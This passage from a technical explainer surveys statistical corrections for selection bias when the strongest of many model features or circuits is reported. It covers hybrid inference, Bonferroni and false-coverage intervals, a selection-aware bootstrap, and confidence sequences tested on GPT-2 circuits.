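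Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey limit the interval's width with hybrid inference, which is unrelated to hybrid shrinkage. In the version described in *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024), the team first calculates lower limits that hold for all candidates at once with, for example, 99.5% confidence. It then applies conditional inference, considering only possible effects above the winner's limit, at a slightly higher confidence level so that the overall level stays at 95%. With 10,000 candidates, the limit for a winner at 9 points is about −0.8, so the interval can't extend to −65.

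Hybrid intervals have a weaker guarantee. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) notes that they contain the true effect in 95% of all searches, but not necessarily in 95% of the searches that a particular feature wins. They also require normally distributed errors whose correlations the team knows or can estimate, according to *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024).

Real searches often have several steps, such as ranking latents by activity, screening them and then choosing a strength. Conditional inference requires the set of all datasets that would have led to the same choice, which is difficult to derive by hand for such a search. In *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference*, Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026) present a program that derives this set from the search's code by recording every comparison the code makes. They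 tested it on methods that choose variables for a regression. The resulting p-values are exact if the data are normal with known covariance and the algorithm always makes the same choice from the same data. A search that samples new answers partway through would not meet the last condition.

### Intervals for many features

Simultaneous intervals are simpler. The team gives all $K$ candidates intervals wide enough that, with 95% probability, every interval contains its candidate's true effect. The winner's interval then contains its true effect at least 95% of the time, whatever rule the team used to choose it. With a Bonferroni correction for 10,000 features and a noise of 2 points, each interval extends 9.1 points to either side of its estimate. In the earlier example, the winner's estimate averages 8.6 points, so its interval runs on average from about −0.5 to 17.7. This includes the true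 effect of 1.7, but the interval is still centered on the inflated estimate.

A team that reports many features can use narrower intervals. In 2005, Benjamini and Yekutieli proposed controlling the false coverage rate, which is the expected share of reported intervals that miss the true effect. If the team reports $R$ of $K$ features, it gives each one an interval with confidence level

$$1-\frac{R\,\alpha}{K}$$

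With 100 features reported out of 10,000 and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is a 99.95% interval, which extends 7.0 points to either side. If the team reports only the winner, the interval is the same as the Bonferroni interval. The guarantee has the same limits as the false discovery rate guarantee, so the top feature's interval may miss the true effect more than 5% of the time.

### Repeating the search on resampled data

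The selection-aware bootstrap estimates the bias by repeating the search many times. Karim (2026), in *Does a Developed Comorbidity Index Really Add Value?*, developed it for medical scores that predict survival from a patient's other illnesses. Researchers often build several versions of such a score, keep the best one and claim that it predicts better than an established score. For model features, the procedure could work as follows:

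1. Draw prompts at random from the original set, with replacement, until the new set is the same size. If the prompts come from templates, draw whole templates.
2. Repeat the entire search on the new set and record the winner's effect.
3. Subtract the same feature's effect on the original prompts.
4. Do this several hundred times and subtract the average difference from the reported effect.

If the team has saved every candidate's effect on every prompt, this requires no further runs of the model.

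The usual medical correction resamples the patients but keeps the version that won the first time, so it doesn't account for the luck in choosing that version. In Karim's simulations with equally good versions, 95% intervals from the usual correction contained the true difference 94% of the time with one version but only 70% with 100. With the selection-aware bootstrap, coverage fell only from 94% to 91%. When the best of 100 versions was no better than the established score, the usual correction led to a false claim of improvement 30% of the time and the selection-aware bootstrap did so 7% of the time, compared with a target of 2.5%.

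More patients would not fix the usual correction, because the bias it misses and the standard error both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the bias stays equally large relative to the interval. With 20 versions, the usual intervals contained the true value 78% of the time with 100 patients and 79% with 300. But in real health-survey data where the versions differed in quality, the usual correction worked well with larger samples because the selected version was actually better than the others.

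The selection-aware bootstrap still leaves some bias because it treats the estimates as the true effects, even though the estimates are more spread out. It therefore underestimates how much luck inflates the winner's estimate. In the earlier example with 10,000 features, the bootstrap would lower the winner's estimate from 8.6 points to about 3.5 on average, removing about three-quarters of the bias. Karim also notes that the theory is incomplete when candidates are exactly tied.

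### Checking results repeatedly

A team can also select a result by choosing when to stop collecting data. Suppose it tests the effect after every 100 prompts and stops as soon as the effect is significant. Each test adds another candidate result to select from. If the feature has no effect, ten such tests at the 0.05 level give about a 19% chance of a significant result.

A confidence sequence lets a team check its results as often as it likes and stop whenever it wants. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, and the probability that they all contain the true value is at least 95%. In Certified Interventional Fidelity (July 2026), Asiaee applies confidence sequences to interventions on a model's parts. The team must first state which prompts and interventions the claim covers and choose a score between 0 and 1.

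The simplest version, based on Hoeffding's inequality, divides the permitted 5% error among all possible sample sizes. After $n$ samples, the interval extends

$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

to either side of the average, where $\delta$ is 0.05. After 2,000 samples this is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for an interval that allows only one look.

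A second version uses the same betting idea as e-values. For each possible true average $m$, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets against $m$. After $n$ scores $B_1, \dots, B_n$, the gambler has

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda_t(B_t-m)\big)$$

dollars, where the bet $\lambda_t$ depends only on earlier scores. If $m$ is the true average, the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%, so the team can rule out any $m$ for which the gambler gets that far. When the scores vary little, the gambler wins quickly against wrong values.

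Asiaee tested both versions on circuits for the name-prediction task in GPT-2 small. The score was recovery, the share of the logit difference that returns when the circuit's activations from a normal prompt replace those in a corrupted one. For a circuit of 13 heads, average recovery was 0.972. The betting version needed 102 samples to certify that recovery is at least 0.90, while the simpler version needed 1,875.

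The figure of 102 samples applies to a single circuit chosen in advance. When a team scans $K$ candidates, one of Asiaee's options is to divide the allowed error $\delta$ equally, giving each candidate $\delta/K$. With 10,000 candidates, the gambler would need 200,000 dollars instead of 20. The logarithm of the new target is about four times that of the old one, so certifying a similar circuit would take roughly 400 samples. The best candidate's certificate would then hold despite the selection, but its average score could still be too high, so the team should also report the certified lower limit.

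Asiaee states that the method certifies an estimate only for the chosen score and distribution of interventions. It can't establish that the score measures the right thing or that the proposed explanation matches the model's causal structure. The choice of intervention can change the estimate considerably. In one of Asiaee's experiments, a simplified image classifier agreed with the original network 99% of the time when the test swapped a tenth of its units between two images, but only 69% when it swapped half. The guarantee also assumes that prompts are independent, so prompts made by filling in a few templates don't qualify.

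### Choosing a correction

| Method | What it needs | Main cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal shrinkage | Every candidate's estimate, normally distributed effects | Pulls in real outliers | A few large effects among many zeros |
| Tweedie's formula | Thousands of estimates with known, normal noise | No interval from the basic formula | The winner has few neighbours |
| Hybrid shrinkage | The usual spread of effects | Weaker correction for large estimates | Moderate estimates when most candidates do nothing |
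| Conditional inference | The exact selection rule, normal errors with known correlations | Wide intervals | The winner barely won |
| Hybrid inference | The same, plus limits for all candidates | A guarantee only on average over searches | The errors are far from normal |
| Simultaneous intervals | The number of candidates | Very wide intervals | The reader takes the middle as the estimate |
| False-coverage intervals | The numbers tested and reported | Some reported intervals will miss | The reader relies on one interval |
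| Selection-aware bootstrap | Every candidate's effect on every prompt | Hundreds of repeated searches | Many candidates are nearly equal, so some bias remains |
| Confidence sequence, error split by $K$ | A bounded score, independent prompts | More samples per candidate | The score or prompts don't match the claim |

All these methods need an accurate measure of the noise. The correction in Tweedie's formula, for example, is proportional to $s^2$. If a team treats prompts from the same template as independent and calculates a noise of 1 point when it is really 2, the formula will make only a quarter of the necessary correction.

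No method was best in all of the simulations by Berman and colleagues. Cross-fitting worked best when the two versions of a product were similar, and bootstrap methods often had a low mean squared error when they differed moderately. A correction can also do harm. Fontanari and Santos found that a popular correction for regression to the mean in ecology is biased, while an unbiased alternative is often too noisy to use in small studies. They recommend leaving the estimate uncorrected and comparing it with the result that measurement error alone would produce. A team that can't defend the assumptions behind a correction could similarly publish the raw estimate next to the largest estimate it would expect from the search if no feature had a real effect.
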